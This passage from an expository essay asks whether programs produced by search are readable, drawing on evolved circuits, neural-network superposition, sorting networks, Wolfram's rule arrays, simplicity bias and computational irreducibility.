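The experiment started with random circuits in four populations of 1,000. A circuit's score rose with the fraction of inputs it got right and fell by 0.05 for an extra gate. After a few thousand generations, the populations reached the best possible score. The researchers measured modularity, the degree to which a network divides into clusters with few links between them. Values near zero mean no modules, and values above 0.3 are typical of modular networks. Across four tasks of this kind, the evolved circuits averaged 0.15. Kashtan and Alon had seen the same tendency in their 2005 experiments,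 and in such simulations even designs that start out modular typically lose their modularity as they evolve.

The twelfth gate lets the reader study the circuit one block at a time. An equality block has two inputs, so a four-row table fully describes what it does. With only two blocks this hardly matters, because the whole circuit has just 16 possible inputs. A circuit comparing ten pairs would have 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible inputs, but a reader who spotted ten identical blocks would need only the four-row table and an account of how the blocks' outputs combine.

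Kashtan and colleagues also found conditions that produced the 12-gate design. They gave each population a different task built from the same sub-tasks, and every 100 generations they wiped out one population and let its neighbours recolonise the space. Average modularity rose to 0.40. Circuits with separate blocks won because they could adapt quickly to a neighbour's task, which made up for the extra gate.

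The paper gives two reasons for the tangled circuits. The search penalises gates, and modular designs are very rare among the circuits that solve a task, so even a search without the penalty might seldom find one. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

### Superposition in neural networks

Neural networks seem to share parts on a much larger scale. Each layer holds a list of numbers, one for each neuron. Researchers often treat each feature, meaning a property of the input, as a direction in the space of all such lists. With *m* neurons, at most *m* directions can be at right angles to one another. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) showed that small networks can represent more than *m* features by letting the directions overlap. This is called superposition.

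Their model squeezes *n* numbers into *m* and then tries to recover them:

*h* = *Wx*  and  *y* = max(0, *W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Here *x* lists the strengths of the *n* features, *h* lists the values of the *m* neurons, and *y* is the attempted copy of *x*. Training adjusts the table of weights *W* and the offsets *b*. Each column *wᵢ* of the table is the direction for one feature. Multiplying out gives the output for feature *i* as

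*yᵢ* = max(0, Σⱼ (*wᵢ* · *wⱼ*) *xⱼ* + *bᵢ*).

Every other active feature *j* therefore leaks into the reading for *i*, in proportion to the overlap *wᵢ* · *wⱼ*.

The simplest case has two features and one neuron. The features have directions +1 and −1, so the neuron holds *x*₁ − *x*₂, and the offsets are zero. If only one feature is active, the neuron is positive for the first and negative for the second, and the outputs are right. But if both have strength 1, the neuron holds 0 and the network loses both. Sharing a neuron this way works only when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

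Three features can share two neurons in the same way, with directions 120 degrees apart, so that any two directions overlap by −½. When one feature is active at strength 1, the raw readings are 1, −½ and −½, and setting the negative values to zero gives the correct answer. The features are harder to identify by inspecting one neuron at a time. If the first feature points along the first neuron, that neuron takes the values 1, −½ and −½ for the three features, so it responds to all of them rather than representing just one.

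Later papers describe this trade-off in more detail. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) treats the overlaps as a measure of the distortion that comes with greater capacity. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the case where all features matter equally. The network can keep up to *m* features at right angles. Beyond that number, the directions must overlap, and the network either drops some features or represents all *n*. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was "very unclear" what would carry over from their toy models to real networks.

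In these models the network only has to store features and read them back. *Compressed Computation* (2025) points out that this involves very little computing. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, asked how much sharing is possible when the network also has to compute with its features, for example by taking the AND of many pairs.

The lower bound comes from counting. Suppose a network design can rearrange *m* features into any order, depending on its parameters. Each of the *m*! possible orders needs different parameter values, so the parameters must hold at least about log₂(*m*!) bits, which is roughly *m* log₂ *m*. For a million features, that comes to 18.5 million bits. If the network stores them in one *n* × *n* table of 8-bit parameters, *n* must be at least about 1,520. A design with a separate neuron for each feature would need a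 million neurons.

This argument assumes that the network never makes a mistake. Adler and Shavit use Kolmogorov complexity to extend it to networks that make some errors. In general, computing *m*′ output features takes at least on the order of √(*m*′ log *m*′) neurons, while storing them can take as few as log *m*′. Sharing neurons between features can therefore save many neurons, but far fewer than the storage results alone would suggest.

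Adler and Shavit also built a network that comes close to the bound, using on the order of √*m*′ log *m*′ neurons. It computes pairwise ANDs without any errors, as long as few inputs are active at once. Where no input affects too many outputs, the network sends inputs along channels that belong to particular outputs, and the channels themselves overlap in the neurons. Looking at single neurons would reveal very little of this. Yet people designed the network and proved it correct, so heavy sharing doesn't by itself rule out an explanation. Readers of a trained network mostly lack the plan. (Adler and Shavit report that later work found the channel technique in small networks trained in the ordinary way, so here at least a human plan gave researchers something to look for.)

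The circuits that training produces may not resemble the efficient ones in the proofs. *Compressed Computation* limited the number of neurons in its toy model but allowed it many parameters. The trained circuits were dense, unlike Adler and Shavit's sparse design. When neurons are scarce but connections are plentiful, there is no particular pressure during training to keep the wiring simple.

### Charging for connections

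Optimising for efficiency can help the reader when connections are the scarce resource. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, evolved small neural networks to detect whether an eight-pixel "retina" had an object on both its left and right halves. The search selected only for correct answers in 50 runs, and also for fewer and shorter connections in another 50.

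| After 25,000 generations | Correct answers only | Correct answers and cheap connections |
|---|---|---|
| Median modularity | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in different modules | none | 56% |
| Median share of correct answers | 0.98 | 1.0 |

Penalising connections made the networks better at the task as well as more modular. Clune and colleagues suggest that the penalised networks had fewer parameters to get right, and that a mutation in one module was less likely to damage the other. The penalised networks also adapted faster when the task changed to reporting an object on *either* side. They needed a median of 3 generations to solve it perfectly, against 65 for networks evolved without the penalty.

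The researchers then searched for the best network at each combination of modularity and connection cost. They found perfect networks at every level of modularity, which helps to explain why rewarding correct answers alone didn't favour modules. But the perfect networks with the lowest connection costs were highly modular. In a follow-up, *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) found that penalising connections also led networks to arrange their modules in a hierarchy, which didn't happen without the penalty even when the task was hierarchical.

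In the experiment with NAND gates, economy led to tangled circuits instead, partly because the search penalised gates rather than connections and partly because the building blocks were different. Every NAND gate has two inputs, so the 12-gate circuit has 24 connections into its gates and the 11-gate circuit has 22. Penalising connections would therefore also have favoured the tangled 11-gate circuit. A neuron in the retina network can have more or fewer connections, so evolution could cut links between the left and right sides without removing neurons.

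The retina task also divides obviously into halves. Clune and colleagues tried a task that doesn't, in which networks had to report whether any four pixels were on. Penalising connections still made the networks more modular, but they were less modular than those on the retina task.

The experiments rule out the claim that any pressure for efficiency destroys structure. They support a narrower claim, that a search tends to give up whatever structure uses more of the resource it is saving. They don't show that penalising connections makes a network easy to explain. Even with the penalty, 44% of the runs on the main task didn't put the left and right inputs in different modules, and a module can itself be hard to understand.

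### What happens to the author's plan

In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010, revising work first presented in 2001), Barak, Goldreich and colleagues quip that "total unintelligibility is the natural state of computer programs". Their paper is about obfuscators, which rewrite a program so that it does the same job but reveals less about how its author wrote it.

One kind of obfuscator is the indistinguishability obfuscator. By definition, if it obfuscates one of any two circuits that have the same size and compute the same function, nobody with a realistic amount of computing time can do noticeably better than chance at telling which of the two was the original.

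Barak and colleagues describe a simple but very slow obfuscator of this kind. Every circuit can be written as a string of symbols, and the strings can be put in dictionary order. Given a circuit, the obfuscator goes through all circuits of the same size in that order and returns the first one that computes the same function. It returns the same result for any two equivalent circuits of the same size, so nobody can tell from the result which one it was given.

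Suppose one programmer writes a rule for opening a door as "*x* and *y*, or *x* and *z*", using three gates. Another writes "*x*, and either *y* or *z*", using two gates plus a third that does nothing. The first programmer was thinking of two situations in which the door should open. The second was thinking of two requirements, one of which could be met in either of two ways. After obfuscation both circuits are the same three-gate circuit, so studying it cannot reveal which idea it started from.

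An exhaustive search for a smallest program also discards the programmer's division of the code into parts. If the search breaks ties by a fixed rule, its result depends only on the function being computed. A superoptimiser will therefore produce the same program from carefully structured code as from messy code, provided the two are equivalent, and the result will reflect the programmer's division only by accident.

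That is a real loss to the reader, but the result may still be readable. The definition compares two obfuscated circuits and doesn't specify how hard either must be to understand. For example, the smallest circuit for the AND of two inputs is a single AND gate, which is easy to read.

Goldwasser and Rothblum (2007), in *On Best-Possible Obfuscation*, stress that a small equivalent circuit can reveal a great deal about the original. An extreme case is a large circuit that outputs 0 for every input. Nobody knows a fast general method for detecting this from the circuit, because doing so amounts to solving the satisfiability problem, a standard hard problem in computer science. The smallest equivalent of such a circuit is the constant 0, so minimising the circuit would reveal the most important fact about it.

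They therefore proposed a stronger standard, under which an obfuscated program must reveal no more than any other program of similar size that computes the same function. Obfuscators that run in a reasonable time meet this standard exactly when they are indistinguishability obfuscators. This equivalence doesn't hold for slow obfuscators, so the dictionary-order search is not guaranteed to meet the stronger standard.

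In their main theorem, Barak and colleagues use a standard cryptographic assumption to prove that there is a family of programs whose original code anyone can quickly reconstruct from any efficient program that does the same job. They call the example "somewhat contrived", but it shows that replacing a program with an equivalent one doesn't always destroy the information its author put in.

### Sorting sixteen numbers

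Sorting networks make it possible to measure how much less efficient a readable design is. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparators, each of which compares the values on two numbered wires and swaps them if the larger one is on the lower-numbered wire. Five comparators are enough to sort four inputs. The first four compare wires 0 and 2, then 1 and 3, then 0 and 1, then 2 and 3. This puts the smallest value on wire 0 and the largest on wire 3, so the fifth comparator only has to sort the values on wires 1 and 2.

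In 1964 Kenneth Batcher invented a design that works for many sizes. It sorts the two halves of the input separately, using smaller copies of itself, and then merges the two sorted lists. The merging step is also recursive. It merges the items in even positions of both lists (counting from 0), merges those in odd positions, interleaves the two results, and ends with a row of comparators between neighbours.

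There is a short proof that it works, which relies on the fact that a network that sorts every list of 0s and 1s also sorts every other list. In a sorted list of 0s and 1s, the even positions hold either as many 0s as the odd positions or one more. Across two such lists, the even positions therefore hold zero, one or two more 0s than the odd positions. If the difference is zero or one, the interleaved result is already in order. If it is two, exactly one neighbouring pair is out of order, and the final row of comparators swaps it.

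The same description gives the number of comparators. Merging two single items takes 1 comparator. If *M*(*n*) is the number needed to produce a merged list of length *n*, then

*M*(*n*) = 2*M*(*n*/2) + *n*/2 − 1,

which gives 3, 9, 25 and 65 for lengths 4, 8, 16 and 32. Sorting *n* items takes two sorts of half the size plus a merge, so 16 inputs take 19 + 19 + 25 = 63.

Wolfram's *Sorting networks*, a note to *A New Kind of Science*, gives the same total and compares it with the 60 used by a network that Milton Green invented in 1969. The table in Dobbelaere's *Smallest and fastest sorting networks for a given number of inputs* still lists 60 as the record.

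| Inputs | Comparators in Batcher's design | Fewest known | Proven minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| 16 | 63 | 60 | at least 57 |
| 32 | 191 | 185 | at least 147 |

Up to eight inputs, the regular design needs no extra comparators. Dobbelaere's search program produced a 19-comparator network for eight inputs that makes the same comparisons as a standard form of Batcher's network, with some groups in a different order. At 16 inputs, the regular design uses three more comparators (5%) than the smallest known network, which has 60. The true excess could be as high as six, because nobody has proved that 60 is the minimum. As with machine 1342057, the smallest isn't the fastest, since another known network uses 61 comparators but finishes in nine parallel layers instead of ten.

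Wolfram guesses that the smallest networks typically have "no obvious regularity". This is only partly true of the 60-comparator network that Dobbelaere's program found. In each of its first four layers, every wire takes part in exactly one comparison. These 32 comparators put the smallest value on wire 0 and the largest on wire 15. It is easy to see why, because the smaller values are compared with each other in a knockout tournament, and so are the larger ones. The remaining 28 comparators don't touch those two wires.

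It is much harder to say what those 28 are doing. The sixth layer, for example, compares wires 1 and 4, 2 and 6, 5 and 8, 7 and 10, 9 and 13, and 11 and 14. Replacing each wire number *i* with 15 − *i* gives the same six pairs, and the whole network has this mirror symmetry. But the symmetry only halves the number of comparators that need explaining, and it doesn't explain why they sort. It may not even result from having so few comparators. Dobbelaere mentions replacing an asymmetric network for 14 inputs with a symmetric one of the same size, which suggests that he prefers symmetry.

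Automated search doesn't fully explain the irregularity, because Green made his network by hand. Dobbelaere remarks that the last three layers of the network his program found independently are identical to Green's.

Most clearly, the 60-comparator network lacks a rule that carries over to other sizes. Batcher's few-sentence explanation works equally for 16, 32 or a million inputs. The best network known for 32 inputs uses Batcher's merge rather than a scaled-up version of the 16-input design. It has 185 comparators, the same number as two 60-comparator networks joined by a 65-comparator merge.

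## How often a search lands on a readable program

A search can return an unreadable program even when it isn't set up to favor small or fast ones. A program is readable here if people can find an explanation of it with reasonable effort. The search accepts any program that scores well, so if few of the programs that work are readable, it will usually return an unreadable one. This argument supports the second premise, and it would hold even if readable code were no larger or slower.

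### The counting argument

Suppose that a share *r* of the working programs are readable, and that the search is *b* times as likely to return any given readable program as any given unreadable one. The chance that it returns a readable program is then

*br* / (*br* + 1 − *r*).

If *b* is 1, the chance is *r*. If one working program in a million is readable, a search that favours readable programs by a factor of 1,000 returns one in only about 1 of every 1,000 runs. The factor would have to be about a million to give a 50% chance.

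So the argument assumes that *r* is small and that *b* isn't large enough to make up for it. Nobody has proved either assumption in general, partly because no definition of readability is precise enough for counting readable programs. The usual reason for thinking *r* is small is that readability adds requirements beyond correctness, and each one rules out many candidates. Kashtan and colleagues, for instance, found that modular designs were very rare among the circuits that solved their tasks.

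The assumption about *b* could be wrong, though it seems plausible because readability isn't part of the score. A search might still favour readable programs if the way it generates candidates makes them more common or easier to reach.

### Wolfram's rule arrays

The experiments in Wolfram's 2024 essay show what a search finds when it doesn't select for readability. They use rule arrays, which are grids of cells, each 0 or 1, that a computer fills in from the top row down. A rule array works like a cellular automaton, except that each position in the grid has its own rule, usually one of two. The choices of rule make up the program, and Wolfram treats them as a crude stand-in for the weights of a neural network.

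Wolfram trained the arrays by random mutation, switching the rule at one position at a time. In one example, the available rules were Rule 4 and Rule 146, and the target was a pattern that starts from a single 1 and survives for exactly 50 steps. Different sequences of mutations led to different solutions. A few were simple and needed only a few mutations, but most had fairly complex behaviour that, in his view, just happened to work.

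A person can solve this task easily. Under Rule 4, a 1 with 0s on both sides stays where it is, and under Rule 146 it disappears. So we can fill the grid with Rule 4 and put a single Rule 146 directly below the starting cell, in row 51. Wolfram points out that such a simple solution exists, but that mutation normally doesn't find it.

A little counting shows why. Below a lone 1, only three positions in the next row matter, because cells surrounded by 0s stay 0 under both rules. There are eight ways to choose the rules at those three positions:

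| Number of choices | 1s in the next row |
|---|---|
| 3 | one (directly below, or one place to the left or right) |
| 4 | two or three |
| 1 | none |

Even if no row contains more than one 1, the pattern can take 3⁵⁰ different routes through 50 steps, or about 7 × 10²³. These routes are equally likely in an array filled in by coin flips, and only one of them is the straight line. Half of the choices also produce extra 1s, which can interact in more complicated ways.

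In every array with a wandering route, a single 1 survives for 50 steps, and then the array removes it. That one sentence explains all of these arrays, even though their paths look irregular. The tidy solution is therefore much rarer than the solutions that people can explain.

Mutation doesn't sample arrays evenly, either, and its results depend on where it starts. The tidy solution is one mutation away from a grid filled with Rule 4. In a similar task, where the two rules were AND and XOR, Wolfram tried every mutation at each step and took the best. This method followed what he calls a very "mechanical" path from a uniform grid to a solution. So the choice of starting point can raise *b* even when the search doesn't reward readability.

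The arrays also learned harder targets. In one experiment, the position of a 1 in the top row stood for a number *x*, and its position in the bottom row stood for the value of a step function at *x*. After 50,000 mutations, an array came close to computing the function. Arrays of AND and XOR learned Boolean functions of three inputs, but only those that give 0 when all the inputs are 0, since neither rule can turn 0s into a 1. One evolved array could take the table of such a function as part of its input and apply the function to the rest of the input.

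Wolfram made the most direct comparison between arrays found by search and one built by hand, using the Boolean function behind Rule 30, *a* + *b* + *c* + *bc* modulo 2. With a solver, he found that exactly two AND/XOR arrays of the smallest possible size compute it, and he saw no obvious structure in either. The array he built by hand from the formula was easy to follow with the formula as a guide, but it was considerably larger than the smallest arrays and those found by mutation.

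Wolfram judged the learned arrays to be opaque mostly from pictures of the grids and their patterns, and didn't estimate what share of the working arrays a person could explain. The wandering 1s are a reason to be careful with visual evidence. Still, an explanation of the step-function arrays would have to cover many inputs at once, and nothing in the arrays obviously suggests one.

Wolfram compares automated search to building a wall from found stones. The stones correspond to pieces of complicated behaviour that simple rules produce anyway, and mutation keeps whichever pieces improve the score. Parts that an engineer designs are more like bricks, made in a shape that is sure to fit. But the comparison assumes that most of the stones are irregular. If most were square, a builder who didn't care about shape would still end up with a fairly regular wall.

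### Why random programs favour simple outputs

There is a mathematical reason to expect a search to find many simple, regular structures. Suppose a monkey types at random on a keyboard with *M* keys. Its chance of typing any particular string of 1,000 digits is 1 in *M*¹⁰⁰⁰. *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022) explains that the odds change if a computer runs whatever the monkey types. The program `print "01" 500 times;` has 21 characters and outputs 1,000 digits, so the monkey has a 1 in *M*²¹ chance of producing 010101… with it. A string with no pattern has no such short program, so it is much less likely to appear.

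The coding theorem is the exact version. It concerns a universal computer whose program is generated by coin flips, in a language where no complete program is the beginning of another. The Kolmogorov complexity *K*(*x*) of an output *x* is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. That program alone has probability 2^(−*K*(*x*)), so the probability of getting *x* is at least that much. Leonid Levin proved that it is at most a constant factor larger.

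Most systems of practical interest are not universal computers. For these, Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a weaker result. Take a fixed procedure that turns *n*-bit inputs into outputs. Anyone who knows the procedure and *n* can run all the inputs and list how often each output occurs. A standard code then gives each output a name of about −log₂ *P*(*x*) bits, where *P*(*x*) is its probability. A common output therefore has a short description. Replacing the Kolmogorov complexity, which nobody can compute in general, with an estimate *K̃*(*x*) from a compression program gives the approximate bound

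*P*(*x*) ≲ 2^(−*aK̃*(*x*) − *b*),

where *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the procedure (this *b* has nothing to do with the factor above).

The bound applies only if the procedure is nonlinear, has many possible outputs, has far more inputs than outputs, and is simple compared with a typical output. Dingle and colleagues illustrate the simplicity condition with a procedure that multiplies the input by a random 32 × 32 table of 1s and −1s and keeps only the signs. Some outputs are much more common than others, but the common ones are no simpler, because the table is complex. The procedure also must not produce many pseudorandom outputs, which have short programs but which a compression program cannot compress.

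Where the conditions hold, the bias can be strong. In a model of a cell's daily rhythm, half of the inputs produced just 2% of the outputs. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argues that neural networks also meet the conditions, with their parameters as the inputs and the functions they compute as the outputs. But *Exploring simplicity bias in 1D dynamical systems* (2024) cautions that nobody fully understands which systems show the bias.

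Johnston and colleagues tested whether the bias survives selection. In their model, a 384-bit genome specifies which edges of square tiles stick together, and the tiles assemble into larger shapes. The score depended only on size and was highest for shapes made of 16 tiles, so all 13,079,255 shapes of that size scored the same. Yet the 17 most symmetrical made up about 30% of the shapes that the evolving populations settled on. Each shape's frequency closely matched its frequency among random genomes.

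A symmetrical shape repeats the same few kinds of edge, so only a few parts of the genome must have particular values to produce it. If the shape fixes *k* of the 384 bits, about 2^(384−*k*) genomes produce it, and every additional fixed bit halves that number. The search in this experiment therefore strongly favoured symmetrical results, even though its score took no account of symmetry.

The bias tends to make an individual simple output more likely than an individual complex one. Dingle, Camargo and Louis warn that complex outputs may still be more common overall, because there can be so many more of them. Similarly, the straight line in the rule array is as likely as any other single route, but there are so many others that random sampling would almost never produce it.

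### Does a simple output mean a readable program?

Johnston and colleagues measured the symmetry of the shapes, whereas Wolfram looked at the arrays and how they ran. Both results can be right, because a messy program can have a simple output.

In many searches, the specification fixes the output for every input. Every correct program for the sign function gives the same answers, so a bias among outputs can't favour one correct program over another. This bias matters more when many different functions pass the tests, because the search will probably find one of the simpler ones. That may make the program's answers on new inputs easier to predict, though not easier to explain.

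Most programs that produce a given simple output are messy. Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, stress that a program for a given output may or may not be simple. A simple output is common because it leaves many of the program's bits free, and those free bits make most of its programs messy. Suppose a tile shape fixes 40 of the 384 bits in a genome. About 2³⁴⁴ genomes produce it, and fewer than one in a thousand of these have a description shorter than 334 bits.

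Their RNA results show the opposite case. RNA is a chain molecule whose sequence determines the shape it folds into. Two symmetrical shapes had the same estimated complexity, but random sequences produced one about 560 times as often as the other. The rarer shape has several isolated bonds, which RNA doesn't easily form, so only specially ordered sequences fold into it. The most complex sequence for that shape scored 8.6 on their complexity scale, compared with 21.4 for the most complex sequence for the common shape.

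Some of the irrelevant parts of a program are easy to remove. To measure the complexity of a tile shape, Johnston and colleagues sampled genomes that produced it, stripped out the redundant information and took the shortest result. Unused instructions can be deleted from a program in the same way, and what remains may well be readable. Irrelevant parts are harder to remove when they affect the calculation and cancel out later, because a reader has to work out that they cancel before ignoring them.

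A search for the smallest program would also remove the filler. But without free bits, there would be little reason for simple outputs to have more programs than complex ones. And short programs aren't necessarily readable, as the three-state Turing machine 600720 shows. The bias towards simplicity therefore weakens the assumption that search is indifferent to order, but it gives much more reason to expect order in what a program does than in the program itself.

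### What a search can reach with only a score

In practice, a search has to get from a poor program to a good one, and some good programs are much harder to reach than others. We have ignored this so far by treating search as a kind of sampling. *The program is still there* (Silva, 2026), a single-author preprint, puts a lower limit on the work required by searches whose only information about a candidate is its score. Random mutation and evolution usually work this way, but gradient descent also uses the slope of the score.

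Silva treats a program as a form with blank fields for choices such as which operation to use or which register to read. Each field has *d* options. The search starts from a baseline, which is one way of filling in the fields. A set of fields is *coupled* if changing only some of them never alters the score, but some change to all of them at once improves it. The *coupling width*, κ, is the size of the largest coupled set.

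There are (*d* − 1)^κ ways to change every field in that set. Suppose that *m* of them improve the score. Until the search tries one of these, it may get the baseline score every time and learn nothing about where to look. In the worst case, a search with no randomness has to score (*d* − 1)^κ − *m* + 1 candidates. Making random choices doesn't help much: the average cost in the worst case is still at least proportional to

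(*d* − 1)^κ / *m*.

For five coupled fields and one improving combination, (*d* − 1)^κ is 16,807 with eight registers to choose from and about 418 million with 54 operations. Silva notes that when *m* is 1, this reduces to a known result about searching for a needle in a haystack.

One of Silva's examples shows how much the number of attempts a search needs depends on whether the score rewards partial progress. The program contains a hidden 40-digit binary number, with one digit in each field. If the score rises with each digit the search gets right in turn, the best possible search needs 21 attempts on average. If the score rises only when a block of five is right, it needs 125. If all 40 have to be right at once, it needs about 550 billion. In a closely related example with full coupling, anyone who can see the output can work out the whole number from its first term with a little arithmetic.

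Knowledge can replace some of the search. Silva proves a "conservation law" for this trade, under which each bit of knowledge about the problem's structure at most halves the number of candidates left to score. If *s* is the target output and *N* its length,

bits of knowledge + log₂(candidates to score) ≥ *c* · *K*(*s*) − O(log *N*),

where *c* = log₂(*d* − 1)/log₂ *d*, or 0.995 for 54 operations. The last term allows for a small correction that grows with the logarithm of *N*.

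This law needs much stronger conditions than the lower bound does. The score must record only whether a candidate reproduces the whole target. Exactly one program in the search space must generate the target, and describing that program must take as many bits as picking one candidate from the whole space. The rest of the program's structure must take few bits to describe, and the knowledge must be a re-encoding that keeps the coupling and the single improving combination.

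Silva also built a search system that found programs for 2,383 of 3,914 number sequences. Many of the sequences were duplicates, and the system solved 606 of the 2,095 distinct ones. One part of the system works out, without using the score, how the operations in a program connect. It runs quickly, but Silva proves that it misses almost all the sequences in a broad class. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, every fast method misses some targets that have short, fast programs.

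The lower bound applies equally to all programs, readable or not, but it bears on the counting argument. If, for example, only one in a thousand of the improving combinations is readable, and finding the others gives no clue to where it is, the same reasoning makes the lower bound for reaching a readable one a thousand times higher.

Coupling can also keep a search from reaching a readable design whose parts are useless until they are all in place. The search can more easily reach a tangled program that gets a few more answers right with each change. Wolfram met a small version of this difficulty with the step function. His search soon got stuck when it always took the best single mutation, and he suggested that some improvements might need several mutations at once. Random mutation did better. It also kept changes that left the score the same, so several of them could build up before the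 score improved.

But if each part of a readable design raises the score independently, the search can find the parts one at a time, as in the example with blocks of five digits. So whether a search that uses only a score tends towards tangled programs depends partly on which intermediate steps the score rewards. People can also supply knowledge that the score leaves out, by choosing the building blocks or having a language model trained on human code propose candidates.

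## Whether irreducibility makes a program opaque

Some programs are easy to explain even though there is no shortcut for predicting their output. One is merge sort, a standard method for putting a list in order. The fourth premise, that nobody can explain an irreducible program, is mistaken because predicting a program's output is different from explaining how it works.

### The fastest program has no shortcut

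Suppose program P computes some function, and no other program computes it much faster. A general shortcut to P's output would itself be a much faster program for that function, so no such shortcut exists, and P is irreducible almost by definition.

*Setting the Demons Loose* gives three programs that count the descendants of one bacterium after *n* generations, when each one splits in two every generation. The first adds the new bacteria one by one, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 additions. The second doubles the total once per generation, and the third uses repeated squaring. For 20 generations, the first program makes 1,048,575 additions and the second makes 20 doublings, so the second is a shortcut for the first. A search that keeps improving running time finds such shortcuts and moves towards programs that have none left.

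This supports the third premise without relying on the Principle of Computational Equivalence. But the support is weak, because some very simple programs can't be made much faster either. A program that prints a text backwards is easy to understand, yet no other program can do the job much faster, because it would still have to write every character.

The word "almost" is needed for two reasons. First, Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some functions have no fastest program, because for every program that computes them there is another that is much faster. Second, a fastest program may not be irreducible in the stricter sense of Zwirn and Delahaye, which requires every other program for the function to go through essentially the same states. Another program could be just as fast but go through different states.

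### Merge sort

Merge sort splits a list in half, sorts each half the same way, and merges the results. To merge two ordered lists, it compares their first items, moves the smaller one to the end of the output, and repeats. When one list runs out, it adds the rest of the other list.

Each comparison moves one item, and the last item never needs one. A merge that produces *n* items therefore takes at most *n* − 1 comparisons. If *W*(*n*) is the worst-case total for sorting *n* items, then

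*W*(*n*) = 2*W*(*n*/2) + *n* − 1,

with *W*(1) = 0. When *n* is a power of two, this comes to *n* log₂ *n* − *n* + 1.

No program that sorts only by comparing pairs of items can do much better. A list of *n* different items can arrive in *n*! orders, and each order needs a different rearrangement. A comparison has two possible results, so *k* comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ orders. The program therefore needs at least log₂(*n*!) comparisons in the worst case.

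| Items | Merge sort, worst case | Lower bound | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 49 | 45 | 8.2% |
| 1,024 | 9,217 | 8,770 | 4.8% |
| 1,048,576 | 19,922,945 | 19,458,756 | 2.3% |

(For 16 items, merge sort needs fewer comparisons than any sorting network, because it can use each result to decide what to compare next.)

Merge sort is therefore irreducible when its work is measured in comparisons. The measure matters because a program that can read the digits of numbers can sort them without comparing any two.

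The explanation of merge sort uses an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every step keeps true. During a merge, the invariant is that the output so far is in order and no item still waiting is smaller than any item in the output. Each waiting list is in order, so its first item is its smallest. The program moves the smaller of the two first items to the output. That is the smallest item still waiting, so the invariant remains true. When nothing is waiting, the whole output is in order. The same argument covers the merges that produced the two halves, down to single items, which are already in order.

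That explanation takes only a few sentences and covers lists of every length, while the trace for a million items can contain nearly 20 million comparisons. Someone who understands the explanation still has to make almost all of those comparisons to write out the sorted list.

Irreducibility limits how quickly anyone can compute a result, whereas explaining a program requires a short description. Wiles draws a similar distinction in *Kolmogorov Complexity vs. Computational Irreducibility*, between limits on how briefly anyone can describe an object and limits on how far anyone can speed up a process. Rule 30, for example, fits on one line but generates a process with no known shortcut.

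### The four combinations

A program can be reducible or irreducible, and either kind can be clear or opaque.

| | Clear | Opaque |
|---|---|---|
| **Reducible** | Counting bacteria one by one | The Collatz program, if it always stops |
| **Irreducible** | A cryptographic hash function (presumed irreducible) | Turing machine 600720 (presumed irreducible) |

The Collatz program starts with a positive whole number. If the number is even, the program halves it, and if it is odd, the program triples it and adds one. It repeats this until it reaches 1, and then prints 1. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps and reaches numbers as high as 9,232. People have checked every starting number up to more than 10²⁰, and all of them reach 1, but nobody has proved that every number does.

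If every number does reach 1, a program that prints 1 immediately is a perfect shortcut. The original program's output would then be trivial to predict, even though nobody could explain why it ever produces that output. A large circuit that always outputs 0, but whose wiring makes this hard to see, is a similar case that doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture.

A cryptographic hash function turns a message of almost any length into a short string of bits, called its digest. SHA-256, a widely used standard, cuts the message into 512-bit blocks and keeps a running 256-bit summary. It mixes each block into the summary with 64 rounds of additions, rotations and logical operations, and the final summary is the digest.

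Many systems that store passwords depend on there being no shortcut. They apply a hash thousands of times in a row, so that a thief who steals the stored results has to do the same for every guess. This works only if the thief can't skip to the end. Nobody has proved that. Even a proof of the related claim that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse would settle whether P equals NP, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. (A table of all 2²⁵⁶ possible summaries would be a shortcut, but nobody could build one.)

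People can nevertheless explain much of the design. A hash function is meant partly to make it impractical to find a collision, which is a pair of different messages with the same digest. Ralph Merkle and Ivan Damgård showed why processing the message in blocks is safe if the mixing step is safe.

Suppose two different messages collide. The mixing step then gave the same result for the last block of each. If its inputs differed, the mixing step has a collision. If they were the same, then the last blocks match, as do the summaries that went in with them, and the same argument applies one block back. The last block also records the message's length, so two messages that matched all the way back would be identical. Since these messages are different, the inputs must differ at some block, and the mixing step has a collision there.

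The explanation is incomplete, because nobody has proved that the mixing step resists collisions. Designers have reasons for the operations they choose, but similar reasons have turned out to be wrong. Researchers published collisions for the older hash functions MD5 in 2004 and SHA-1 in 2017. So the design is clear in the sense that people know what the parts are for and how the strength of the whole depends on the mixing step.

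Machine 600720 has no known shortcut or explanation for most inputs. It fits the fourth premise, but the premise is true only if every irreducible program is like it.

### What irreducibility rules out

If a program is irreducible, no method can find its output for every input with much less computation than running it. For an irreducible process that never stops, the computation needed to find its state at step *t* keeps growing with *t*, so no fixed amount of computation can answer every question about its future.

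Questions about whether something will *ever* happen can be harder still. In the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented, each cell of an endless grid is alive or dead, and all cells update together. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive. A live cell survives if it has two or three. As the philosopher Mark Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, points out, the game is universal, so no algorithm can decide for every starting pattern whether it will settle down. No formula could say in advance how long to watch a pattern before giving up, since waiting that long would decide the question. (This follows from universality and doesn't apply to every irreducible program. Merge sort always finishes within a number of steps that anyone can calculate.)

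We can work out a good deal about an irreducible program's behaviour without running it, even for the Game of Life. A dead cell needs three live neighbours to come alive, so a pattern can't spread by more than one cell in each direction per step. A pattern that starts in a 3 × 3 square must therefore fit into a square with sides of 2,209 cells after 1,103 steps.

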